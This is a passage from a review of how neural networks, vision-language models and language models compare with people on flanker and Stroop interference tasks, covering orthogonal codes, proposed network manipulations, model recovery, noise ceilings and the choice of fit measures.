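Jaffe and colleagues cite recordings from people and animals in which the brain appears to separate different kinds of information by coding them orthogonally. In *Orthogonal neural encoding of targets and distractors supports multivariate cognitive control*, Ritz and Shenhav (2024) scanned 29 people as they judged which of two colours was more common among moving dots. They had to ignore the direction of motion, which could favour the same key as the colour or the other key.

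Ritz and Shenhav found that the codes for the strength of the colour signal and the strength of the motion signal were orthogonal in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, but overlapped in the neighbouring superior parietal lobule. The codes for which key each signal favoured were orthogonal even in the superior parietal lobule. The favoured key is the closer parallel to the direction of the birds. Yet participants were still slower and less accurate when the motion favoured the wrong key, so orthogonal codes in one region do not rule out interference in behaviour.

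*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, also cited by Jaffe and colleagues, found activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex that matched an orthogonal arrangement of task information. Networks trained in one particular way had predicted this arrangement.

Research on memory provides a closer match to the overlap result. Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, reanalysed brain scans of people who remembered the tilt of a striped pattern while other tilted patterns appeared. They also used principal angles, but subtracted the angle between two estimates of the same code to correct for measurement noise. The codes for the remembered and distracting tilts were separate in both experiments they analysed, though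 the separation was somewhat smaller in the one where the distractors made people's memory worse.

This is the pattern the overlap account predicts, but the experiments used different groups of people and different distractors. Degutis and colleagues did not manipulate the overlap either. *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams* (2024) tests for separation in another way, by training a classifier to tell two remembered objects apart under one kind of distraction and then testing it under another. If the codes are orthogonal, the classifier should do equally well under both.

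### Changing the overlap directly

A researcher can alter the activity of any unit in a network and let the rest of the network run as usual, a test that would be very difficult in a brain. The published models would be enough for this test.

The first step would be to measure the flanker signal in a layer, as the average shift in activity for each flanker direction. The images should pair every flanker direction equally often with every target direction, so that the shift contains no target signal. The researcher would then split the flanker signal into the part inside the target subspace and the part outside it, and remove an equal amount of one or the other on incongruent trials. The possible explanations predict different results:

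| Explanation | Remove flanker signal inside the target subspace | Remove the same amount outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap causes the errors | Far fewer flanker errors | Little change |
| The total flanker signal causes the errors | Fewer flanker errors | Equally large reduction |
| Overlap is only a by-product | Little change | Little change |

The fifth convolutional layer would be a good place to start, since it is far enough from the output that the result isn't known in advance. The researcher would have to make the change at every position where the filters respond to the flock, because the published measurements used only each filter's strongest response. Removing activity can also disrupt a network by putting it in a state that never occurred in training, but removing the same amount outside the target subspace would partly control for that.

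Researchers could make the opposite change in a task-optimized network by adding flanker signal to its target subspace. This should narrow the correct answer's lead on incongruent images and, with enough added signal, make the network wrongly report the flankers' direction.

Both tests would show whether overlap can cause errors in these networks, but not whether errors require it. To test that, a researcher could fit new VAMs with an added penalty for overlap. If the new models still matched the players' accuracy effects with almost orthogonal codes, overlap would be just one of several ways for a network to reproduce the errors.

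## Do vision-language models show flanker interference like people?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, often make more errors when flankers conflict with the target. But the effect ranges from almost nothing to several times the human effect, depending on the model and how researchers present the task. These models have no reaction times, so researchers compare them with people mainly on accuracy.

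A typical vision-language model joins a vision network to a large language model. The vision network cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with a question, then writes an answer. Developers train the models on huge collections of images and text. Jaffe and colleagues' networks learned the flanker task from thousands of images of one game, whereas a vision-language model gets a sentence or two of instructions.

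This makes errors harder to interpret. A network trained on Lost in Migration can only choose one of four directions, but a vision-language model can also misinterpret the question or fail to identify the middle item. Researchers also have to construct any measure of time, and have tried using the probability of the correct answer, the length of the model's written reasoning and the size of the model.

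### How large is the effect on images?

The largest study is *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose first version covers 108 models. The models had to name the central character in a row of letters or digits, choosing between two options. Each task had 90 congruent and 90 incongruent images. The study also used Stroop images, where the task is to name the ink colour of a colour word.

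In that version, the flanker effects were very consistent across models (t = 17.88 for letters and 16.85 for digits). On the standard tasks, most models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) were nearly perfect on congruent images and below chance on incongruent ones.

The current version covers 47 models and adds other conflicts, such as a picture of an elated person with the label "miserable". Its table of results shows a much smaller flanker effect:

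| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, letters | 87.3% | 86.0% | 1.3 points |
| Flanker, digits | 85.9% | 82.4% | 3.5 points |
| Stroop, ink colour | 96.8% | 93.1% | 3.7 points |
| Picture with a false description | 97.1% | 56.2% | 40.9 points |

Of the first three differences, only the one for digits is statistically significant. But the text of the same version reports an effect of 43 to 45 points for "flanker-style" conflicts. It also reports an average accuracy of 56.7% on incongruent images across all the standard tasks, although the table shows 69% or above for nine of the ten task types. The table is probably more reliable, since it lists both accuracies for every task.

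The choice matters because an effect of 1 to 4 points is close to the human range, while one of 45 points would be far outside it. The human effect ranged from 2 points in the experiment by Stites and colleagues to 8 in the one by Williams and colleagues.

Even by the smaller figures, the models are not human-like. Every character in a congruent image is the same, so a model could name any of them and be right, but the models still got about 13% of the congruent letter images wrong. Conflict between characters doesn't cause those errors, which lower the models' accuracy about ten times as much as incongruent letters do.

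### Can a model's size stand in for time?

Luo and colleagues claim that the models resemble people with limited computational resources, meaning people with too little time. They cite experiments in which participants have to respond at a fixed signal, and the stimulus appears at varying times before it. With less than about 200 ms, people guess. With about 200 to 400 ms, they do well on congruent trials but fall below chance on incongruent ones. With more time, they resolve most of the conflict.

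Luo and colleagues use a model's number of parameters in place of time. On the standard tasks, smaller models had a clear congruency effect and the largest had little or none, so the researchers conclude that more computation resolves conflict.

Luo and colleagues also used harder "squared" tasks. In the flanker version, the model is shown one row of characters and has to choose between two other rows. The correct option is the one whose central character matches the outer characters of the first row. The smallest models performed at chance, while larger ones were above chance when all three rows were congruent and below chance when all three were incongruent. Luo and colleagues compare this drop to the one people show at short processing times, and take it as evidence that the models are processing the conflict and not using a shortcut.

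However, a simple shortcut can produce the same drop. Suppose a model picks whichever option looks most like the first row. Another model might misread the instruction and match centre to centre. With the letters A and B, they would do as follows:

| First row | Correct option | Wrong option | Most similar row | Centre to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | BBBBB | Right | Right |
| AAAAA | BBABB | AABAA | Wrong | Right |
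| AABAA | AAAAA | BBBBB | Right | Wrong |
| AABAA | BBABB | AABAA | Wrong | Wrong |

Both rules are always right in the fully congruent condition (top) and always wrong in the fully incongruent one (bottom), so only the two mixed conditions can distinguish them. In the first version of the study, models did much better in the third condition than in the second, and with letters the second and fourth did not differ reliably. Choosing the most similar row would produce roughly this pattern, but so would strong interference from the outer letters of the options. The result therefore does not rule out conflict, but below-chance accuracy does not prove it.

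The average scores also give little support to an elaborate explanation. In the current version, the models were right on only 56% to 58% of fully congruent squared flanker trials, where guessing gives 50%, and on 33% to 34% of fully incongruent ones. Luo and colleagues report that even GPT-4o, which coped with the standard conflicts, had trouble with the squared ones.

Size is also a poor substitute for time because larger models often have better training and a better vision network, so they may do better for reasons other than more computation. A closer parallel to limiting a person's time would be to limit the computation of a single model, for instance by reading its answer from earlier layers, as early exits do.

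### The task without the image

In text versions of the task, the model receives typed characters, so its errors can't come from items being too small to see. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave six language models a letter version much like the Eriksens' original. The models were almost perfect on congruent strings but right on only 40% to 60% of incongruent ones, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Even when they answered an incongruent string correctly, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent strings.

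Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. Accuracy on incongruent strings rose from 47% to 91% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 64% to 98.5% for one with 32 billion. The length of the reasoning is the most natural equivalent of RT in such a model, because each word it writes takes more computation. But de Langis and colleagues found that the reasoning was equally long on congruent and incongruent trials, so the models showed no congruency effect by this measure.

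The reasoning texts also suggest that some errors come from the instruction. One includes the possibility that the "middle letter" is the third in the sequence rather than the exact centre. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), an earlier version of the study, used strings of 5 to 11 letters and suggested that models might have difficulty with the idea of a centre rather than with ignoring the flankers.

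In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison with people. They tested 54 language models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. The human flanker data came from 519 people. The models received trial sequences that human participants had seen, with typed arrows as the stimuli and LEFT and RIGHT as the answers.

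Incongruent flankers raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in the models and 5.9 in people, but this difference was not reliable. Many of the models were guessing, and guessing on every trial produces no congruency effect. Hou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the 18 of 54 models that were above chance on congruent trials. In these models, the effect was about 38 points, or 32 more than in people.

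Those 18 models, a third of the set, account for the whole average, since a third of 38 is about 12.5. The other 36 must have had an average effect of about zero. The full set therefore seemed similar to people because it mixed models with a very large effect and models with none.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the rule for passing. A model that always reports the flankers gets every congruent trial right and every incongruent one wrong. It therefore passes and shows an effect of 100 points, even if it never located the target. Neutral trials would make a better test, because their flankers have no direction to report. Hou and colleagues included such trials, so they could select the models that are accurate on them and see how much of the 38 points remains.

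The effect has no simple relationship to model size here either. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average effect was 10 points larger than in people, but only four models had a larger effect than people.

### Does one conflict help with the next?

People usually handle an incongruent trial better if the trial before it was also incongruent. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and many take it as a sign that conflict makes people concentrate harder. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tests 13 models for this effect, using images with two colour words side by side or one above the other. The model had to name both ink colours in order. The two words never shared a colour, in ink or in meaning, so the model couldn't benefit from repeating an answer.

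Hu measured the probability each model gave to the correct second colour. In 12 of the 13 models, this probability on an incongruent second word was higher when the first word was incongruent too. The exception was a model with 72 billion parameters that got every image right, so the task may have been too easy for it to show the effect.

Hu then looked inside one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, for a group of internal features that were more active on the second of two conflicts. Setting these features to zero gave the following error rates on an incongruent second word:

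| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed. The features therefore help this model name the ink when the word conflicts with it, and removing them gives stronger evidence of this than a correlation would. But the features do not seem to cause the adaptation, because without them the model still made far fewer errors after an incongruent first word than after a congruent one, and that gap grew from 15 to 38 points. Removing the features may also have done more general damage, because the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a colour.

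A simpler explanation, which Hu also raises as a possibility, is that the first conflict clarifies the task. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. If it is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink, which gives the model an example to follow. Replacing the first word with a row of Xs in blue ink would test this, because the Xs create no conflict but the only possible answer is still the ink colour. If they helped as much as an incongruent word, the effect would come from understanding the task, and there would be no need to compare it with human concentration.

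### Seeing, understanding or conflict?

An error on an incongruent image can have at least four causes, and a few extra conditions would separate them:

| Cause of the error | Target alone | Neutral flankers | Wider spacing | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is too small to see | Still wrong | Still wrong | No help | No help |
| The neighbours obscure the target | Right | Still wrong | Helps | No help |
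| The model misreads the instruction | Right | Still wrong | No help | Helps |
| The responses conflict | Right | Right | May help | May help |

The second cause resembles crowding, which also affects networks trained to recognise objects. Changing the spacing is a weaker test for response conflict, because the human congruency effect also shrinks as the flankers move away.

None of the flanker studies used all four conditions. In the first version of their study, Luo and colleagues separately tested whether models could identify the central and surrounding characters. Accuracy across all the control tasks was 85%, but that figure also includes tests of colours, words and positions. Luo and colleagues also replaced the characters with arrows or symbols and varied the number of flankers, with similar results. The current version describes neither neutral flankers nor a target shown alone.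 Hou and colleagues included neutral trials but didn't use images. Nobody appears to have varied flanker spacing for a vision-language model.

Studies of the Stroop task have better controls. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed models lists of colour words in mismatched ink. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. People remain accurate on long lists. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that the models' accuracy stayed excellent on long lists when the words matched their ink. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that it was also nearly perfect for strings of Xs. The models could therefore identify the colours and follow the instruction, and failed only when the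 words conflicted with the ink.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. CLIP picked the correct ink colour for about 20% of words that named a different colour, but for about 78% when the letters were scrambled into a nonsense word.

In their results, accuracy could also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink of incongruent words correctly 60% of the time after a short question, but only 31% after a longer one that included an instruction to ignore the word. Across other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A study using a single prompt could therefore find a large congruency effect or almost none in the same model.

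Researchers can also separate seeing from answering by looking for the correct information inside the model. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, testing ten models with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. Models that wrongly answered "yellow" encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly. The same method could show whether a model that names the flankers has still encoded the target.

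These results may not carry over to the flanker task. In the Stroop task, a model has to choose between reading a word, which it has been trained on extensively, and naming a colour. In the flanker task, the target and the flankers are the same kind of item and differ only in position, so locating the target may be the harder part.

These findings may not carry over to the newest models either. Patel and his colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but all three date from 2025, and even the October 2026 study by Teker and colleagues used older models. Models that can run code further complicate the comparison with people, because when they ran code they tended to solve the Stroop task perfectly, which Patel regards as avoiding the conflict.

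Lost in Migration would allow a more direct comparison with people. A researcher could show a current model the same flocks that the 75 players saw, ask in several wordings which way the central bird points, and add versions with the central bird alone or surrounded by featureless shapes. The players' records would provide human accuracy and RT for the original images. If the model made errors only when the surrounding birds pointed another way, and its wrong answers matched those birds' direction under every wording, response conflict would be the most likely cause.

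## What can a match or a mismatch with human data show?

When a network slows down or makes more errors on incongruent flankers, researchers may draw any of three conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

- The network predicts human responses. To support this, it has to predict trials that nobody used to fit it, and do so better than a simpler model.
- The network shows interference for the same reason as people. Researchers have to change the suspected cause and find that people and the network react to the change in the same way.
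- The network processes images as people do. One task uses only a small part of vision, so this takes agreement across many different effects, and preferably with recordings from the brain.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, use an example from Guest and Martin to show that accurate prediction doesn't imply a shared mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in entirely different ways. Taking more readings from the two clocks would never reveal this, but an experiment would, because letting the spring run down stops only the mechanical clock.

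*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with quicksort and bubblesort, two methods that sort a list into the same order by different steps. Timing would help tell them apart, because to sort 1,000 shuffled numbers, bubblesort makes up to about 500,000 comparisons, while quicksort makes about 11,000 on average. Reaction times (RTs) can likewise separate models that give the same answers.

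A mismatch supports a safer inference than a match does. If two systems reliably behave differently, either their representations or the step that turns representations into responses must differ, though the difference may be minor.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers call a network "aligned" with people when its behaviour or its internal representations resemble theirs. The word can also mean that an AI system acts according to human values, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call value alignment. These two kinds of alignment can conflict. For example, a visual accumulator model (VAM) learns to copy its player's mistakes, so a network trained on the correct answers would better serve someone who only wants to know which way the central bird points.

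Making a network more human-like can also make it more useful, though. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe work in which adjusting vision models to match human similarity judgments made them better at learning from a few examples and at spotting anomalies. They also cite evidence that better object-recognition models often match human judgments less well. A human-like congruency effect is therefore evidence about a network's value as a psychological model, but it doesn't show whether the network does what its users want.

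### Held-out trials and new conditions

The strength of a test depends on how easily a wrong model would pass it. Suppose a model with the right mechanism passes a test 90% of the time and a model with the wrong one passes 85% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the chance that the mechanism is right only from 50% to 51%. If the wrong model passes 20% of the time instead, a pass raises that chance to 82%. Bowers and colleagues, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call a test "severe" when a model that is wrong in a relevant way would probably fail it.

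Predicting held-out trials is seldom a severe test of mechanism. Here is an invented case in which a player has a congruency effect of 60 ms, which shrinks to 35 ms when the experimenter doubles the distance between the birds:

| | Effect on held-out trials, usual spacing | Effect on new trials, double spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 60 ms | 35 ms |
| Stored averages | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Network A | 60 ms | 38 ms |
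| Network B | 60 ms | 75 ms |

"Stored averages" is a list of the player's mean RTs on congruent and incongruent trials. It has no visual component, yet it does as well as either network on held-out trials. The results in the four rows differ only for the new spacing. The held-out trials used to test the VAMs correspond to the left-hand column.

Even if Network A passed the spacing test, its effect and the player's might shrink for different reasons. The network's might shrink because each early unit covers too small a patch of the image to include two widely spaced birds, and the player's because attention spreads less far. Making the birds larger along with the gaps could help tell these explanations apart. Failing the test would also be ambiguous, because the player has seen birds at many distances in ordinary life, while the network was trained on only one.

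A model can also fit part of the data well even if its mechanism is doubtful. *Model-Based Analysis of Context-Specific Cognitive Control* (2012) applied a linear ballistic accumulator, the same kind of accumulator as in the VAM, to data from nearly 100 people. The model fitted RTs on correct trials well, even though it assumes that evidence builds up at a constant rate, which the researchers suspected was wrong for flanker tasks. They chose it partly because fitting it took less than a minute per person, whereas fitting a model with a narrowing spotlight took hours.

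Matches that nobody trained for, such as RTNet's predictions of which digits slow people down, avoid part of this problem.

### The best-fitting model can be the wrong one

Researchers often compare several fitted networks and treat the one that predicts people best as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this approach with model recovery. In this method, one of the candidate models generates artificial responses, all the candidates are fitted to them, and the analysis succeeds if the model that generated the responses predicts them best.

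They worked with an odd-one-out task in which people see three photographs of objects and choose the one that least resembles the others. An existing data set supplied 4.5 million human choices for fitting. For each of 20 vision networks, Avitan and Golan took the activity of the last layer and fitted a set of weights that remixed it to predict the choices. If S(b,c) is the resulting similarity of photographs b and c, the model picks a as the odd one out with probability

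P(a) = e^(S(b,c)/T) / [e^(S(a,b)/T) + e^(S(a,c)/T) + e^(S(b,c)/T)].

If T is 1 and the similarities are 2 for b and c, 1 for a and b, and 0 for a and c, the model picks a 67% of the time, c 24% and b 9%. A higher T makes the choices more random. Avitan and Golan set T separately for each network so that the simulated choices were as inconsistent as people's.

Each of the 20 networks then served as the source of simulated choices. All 20, including the source, learned new weights from scratch on these choices and were compared on how well they predicted new ones. Repeating this 30 times for each source gave 600 comparisons for each size of data set. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time.

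With a few thousand simulated choices, the analysis found the right network less than 20% of the time. Its accuracy was still below 50% with 100,000 choices and below 80% with 4.2 million. It repeatedly attributed other networks' data to one network, a version of CLIP. Four of the 20 networks ranked, on average, below second place at predicting their own data.

This happened partly because fitting pulled all the networks towards the human pattern, which removed much of what distinguished them. Networks that fitting changed a lot tended to be harder to identify. With less fitting, Avitan and Golan could identify the source more reliably, but the networks predicted real people less well. Differences in the number of adjustable weights did not explain the problem, since giving every network the same number brought no improvement.

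These percentages apply to one task and one set of candidates, so they can't be carried over to flanker experiments. The same concern still applies there, because VAM training is even more flexible. Avitan and Golan left the networks unchanged and remixed only their last layer, while Jaffe and colleagues adjusted every weight.

Nobody appears to have run a recovery test on the VAM. A researcher could generate 25,000 responses from a fitted VAM and another 25,000 from a task-optimized network joined to a decision stage in which the flankers' influence fades. Fitting both models to both sets would show whether that much data is enough to distinguish them. If it isn't, the real players' data can't distinguish them either.

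Success in a simulation would be necessary but not sufficient. Avitan and Golan point out that a simulation always includes the true source of the data among the candidate models, whereas a real comparison never includes the human visual system. They suggest testing models on images chosen to make the models' predictions disagree. For Lost in Migration, these would be flocks for which two fitted models predict clearly different RTs.

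### What the shape of a distribution can rule out

The full distribution of response times might help identify a mechanism when averages can't. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) propose using these distributions as a general way to study systems whose inner workings are hard to observe, including people and large AI systems.

They tested the idea on visual search. People looked for a small face of 7 by 7 black and white pixels in a field of random pixels, which ranged from 400 pixels to nearly 320,000. The researchers compared their search times with those of three models:

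- One samples locations at random and updates a map of where the face might be.
- One keeps the same kind of map but always samples the most probable location next.
- One is a small network of simulated spiking neurons. It moves a window to random places in the image, looks again if it detects something, and keeps no record of where it has already looked.

In all three models, as in people, mean search time grew roughly in proportion to field size, so the means could not distinguish the models. The researchers then divided each search time by the number of pixels, scaled each model's times to fit each person, and compared the shapes of the distributions. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves of person and model, which was smallest for the spiking network and largest for random sampling. A second comparison, based on how probable the human times were under each model,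 ranked the models in the same order.

The two sampling models differ only in where they sample next, so that difference explains the advantage of one over the other. The spiking network differs from both in several ways. It processes the image itself, has finer resolution in the middle of its window, and has each detection checked against the true location, which takes longer in a larger field. Its better fit therefore doesn't show which of these features people share. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar shapes, and that a system using several mechanisms may produce an ambiguous shape.

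The shape of a reaction time distribution is therefore more useful for ruling out models than for identifying the right one, and it is less useful when more competing models produce the same shape. In the flanker task, a rising delta function rules out few models, while fast errors rule out more, including the current VAM.

### Errors as a source of information

Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, provide evidence that fitting a network to behaviour can reveal more about its mechanism than the results so far might suggest. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce whole distributions of responses, including mistakes, and found a feature of brain activity that networks trained for accuracy did not fully reproduce.

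The task tests memory for colours. In the version used with two macaques, the animal saw two coloured squares, one above the other, and after a delay a cue indicated which colour to report. The monkeys sometimes reported the colour of the wrong square, which is called a swap error. Like a flanker error, it is the correct response to the wrong item.

Earlier researchers had recorded activity in the monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex during about 8,700 trials. As the colour of a square changed, the average activity moved around a ring that lay roughly in a plane. The planes for the upper and lower squares were perpendicular before the cue and became parallel after it.

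Radmard and colleagues' networks showed the same rapid and lasting turn when they were trained on responses that included swap errors at about the monkeys' rate. Networks trained only to be accurate did not show it fully. Networks trained by the new method on responses without swap errors also lacked the rapid turn, so changing the training method was not enough. No network was trained on brain recordings, so the match did not come from fitting them.

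Limited behavioural data are a problem for training networks, so Radmard and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic responses from a statistical model. They chose the model's settings by hand instead of fitting it to a particular data set. The comparison is also limited to two animals and one brain area, and the networks produced colours, not reaction times.

The study still gives a good reason to train networks on errors, because the errors carried information about the mechanism that the correct answers did not. But this helps only if the model can produce those errors, and the VAM did not reproduce the players' fast errors. An equivalent check of the VAM would need brain recordings from people playing Lost in Migration. If the overlap between target and flanker codes causes errors in people too, players who make more flanker errors should show more overlap.

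### When a mismatch comes from different limits

A network may fail to behave like people because it lacks some ability, or because it works under different conditions. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes this distinction from linguistics and the study of infants. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under practical limits. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float. They apparently know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

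Firestone recommends making comparisons fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. In one study he describes, researchers altered photographs to fool networks whose input passed through a simulated retina. This blurred the images, so only large alterations survived. People who saw the altered photographs briefly made the same mistakes as the networks. In another study, people labeled meaningless patterns using only the labels available to a network, and they agreed with the network's strange answers more often than expected by chance.

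Task-optimized networks perform the flanker game Lost in Migration without a deadline, motor variability or fatigue. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) advises researchers to account for such differences between people and algorithms when designing human studies, since an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring.

But some human limits, such as random slips, couldn't explain the missing accuracy effect. Slips add errors almost equally to congruent and incongruent trials, so they can't create the effect. Suppose a player would get 99% of congruent and 96% of incongruent trials right, but hits one of the four keys at random on 2% of all trials. Accuracy falls to 97.5% and 94.6%, so the congruency effect remains about 3 points. Time pressure can create a congruency effect because someone who answers before seeing the target clearly has to rely partly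 on the flankers.

In Firestone's examples, limits on performance hide the ability that researchers want to measure, but in the flanker task those limits are much of what they want to measure. Given enough time, nearly everyone can tell which way the middle bird points, so people and networks trained on the task have much the same competence. A network that lacks people's performance limits is therefore an incomplete model of the flanker effect, even if it represents the birds exactly as people do.

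Some differences remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone's main example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this easy, but nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance, although the same networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another. Even this kind of conclusion can be premature, because if several networks without a mechanism fail, another network without it may still succeed. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary, and found that visual reasoning might not need feedback connections after all.

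### Do task-trained networks explain psychological findings?

Bowers and colleagues think researchers have judged networks too generously. Many comparisons give each network one score for how well it predicts responses to a large collection of images. The images differ in shape, colour, texture and background at once, so the score does not show which of these the network relies on. Even when the original experiment varied one feature at a time, as in a comparison of photographs with line drawings, a popular benchmark called Brain-Score averages over the conditions and loses that information.

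They want researchers to test networks on controlled experiments instead, as psychologists test other models. They conclude that, by this standard, current networks account for almost none of the findings in the psychology of vision. Firestone's distinction may excuse some of the failures, but only if someone adds the missing limits to the networks and shows that the human effect then appears.

In one of the replies to the article that the journal published, Tal Golan and other modellers argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, one network's failure counts against that network, and researchers should use that failure to build a better one. Ma and Peters (2020) had already made a related argument in *A neural network walks into a lab*. Psychologists have long taken ideal-observer models, which outperform people, and made them realistic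 by adding noise or limited memory, and researchers can do the same with a network that performs too well.

The reply is reasonable, but if almost any failure leads to a revised network, the general approach becomes hard to refute. Only specific networks with predictions stated in advance can then provide evidence.

Flanker research meets the critics' demand for controlled comparisons better than most work on networks, because its conditions differ only in the direction of the flankers. The results so far give each side some support. Networks trained on Lost in Migration did not show the human accuracy effect, but networks trained to find targets in noisy images showed human-like cueing effects.

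### How precise are the human data?

Noise in the human measurements limits how closely a model can match people. This matters most for differences between individuals, because each person's congruency effect is the difference between two average reaction times and contains the noise of both.

Suppose again that a person's RTs have a standard deviation of 150 ms, and that true congruency effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 ms. With n trials of each kind, the error variance of a measured effect is 2 × 150²/n. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects true differences:

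reliability = 20² / (20² + 2 × 150²/n).

Its square root is the highest correlation to expect from a perfect model, one that knows everybody's true effect:

| Trials of each kind | Standard error of one person's effect | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 ms | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 15 ms | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2,500 | 4 ms | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With 50 trials of each kind, even a perfect model would seem mediocre, but the group average would still be very clear. If 50 people took this short test and had an average effect of 46 ms, the standard error would be about 5 ms. In 2018, Hedge and colleagues called this the reliability paradox. Effects that nearly everyone shows to a similar degree are easy to replicate, which makes them popular with researchers, but they are poor measures of individuals because people differ so little.

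How to interpret a correlation therefore depends on the number of trials. The VAMs' correlation of 0.77 for the RT congruency effect is a real shortfall with about 2,500 held-out trials of each kind, but it would be close to the maximum possible with 200 of each.

This kind of limit is called a noise ceiling. In the odd-one-out data, the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice only 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so a model that is right 65% of the time covers 92% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

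Lost in Migration has no such figure for single images, because the same flock rarely appears twice in exactly the same place. A researcher could still estimate a ceiling for the position effects by splitting each player's trials into two random halves and correlating the two halves' average RTs across positions. Without that ceiling, the median correlation of 0.55 for vertical position might be due to a weak model or to noisy averages.

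### Choosing a measure

Even with perfectly reliable data, different measures can favour different models. Suppose four players have congruency effects of 20, 40, 60 and 80 ms:

| Model | Predicted effects (ms) | Correlation | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20 ms |
| B | 44, 48, 52, 56 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 16 ms |
| C | 30, 30, 70, 70 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 10 ms |

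Model A overestimates everyone by the same amount, and model B almost erases the differences between people, yet both correlate perfectly with the human data. Model C has the smallest average error but the lowest correlation, so a study that reports only correlations would rank it last.

The fullest comparison uses the whole distribution of responses to each image. Ma and Peters recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimizing it makes the human responses as probable as possible under the model. Ma and Peters warn that the divergence measures how much a model and a person differ but not in what way, and that it also counts lapses of attention and slips of the hand, which may not interest the researcher. In flanker studies, people get most trials right, so a model can score well overall even if its few errors have the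 wrong reaction times.

Agreement between a person and a network on single trials needs to be corrected for chance. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 90.5% of trials. Agreement of 93% is therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

No measure is enough alone, so a comparison should combine several that miss different things:

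| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average congruency effect | Whether flankers slow responses or cause errors, and by how much | How the effect changes with speed |
| Correlation across people | Whether the model ranks and spaces people correctly | Constant errors, and differences that are too large or too small |
| Slope across people | Whether the model exaggerates or shrinks differences | Constant errors and scatter |
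| Average absolute error | The typical size of the model's mistakes | Whether the mistakes follow a pattern |
| Delta function | How the RT effect changes from fast to slow responses | Errors |
| Conditional accuracy function | Whether errors are fast or slow | Which wrong response people choose |
| Table of responses by target and flanker direction | Which wrong response people choose | When they choose it |
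| Agreement on single trials, corrected for chance | Whether the same images cause errors | Why they cause them |
| Probability of held-out responses | Overall fit to choices and RTs together | Where the fit fails, especially on rare errors |
| Predictions for new conditions | Whether the model works beyond the situation it was fitted to | Rival mechanisms that predict the same change |
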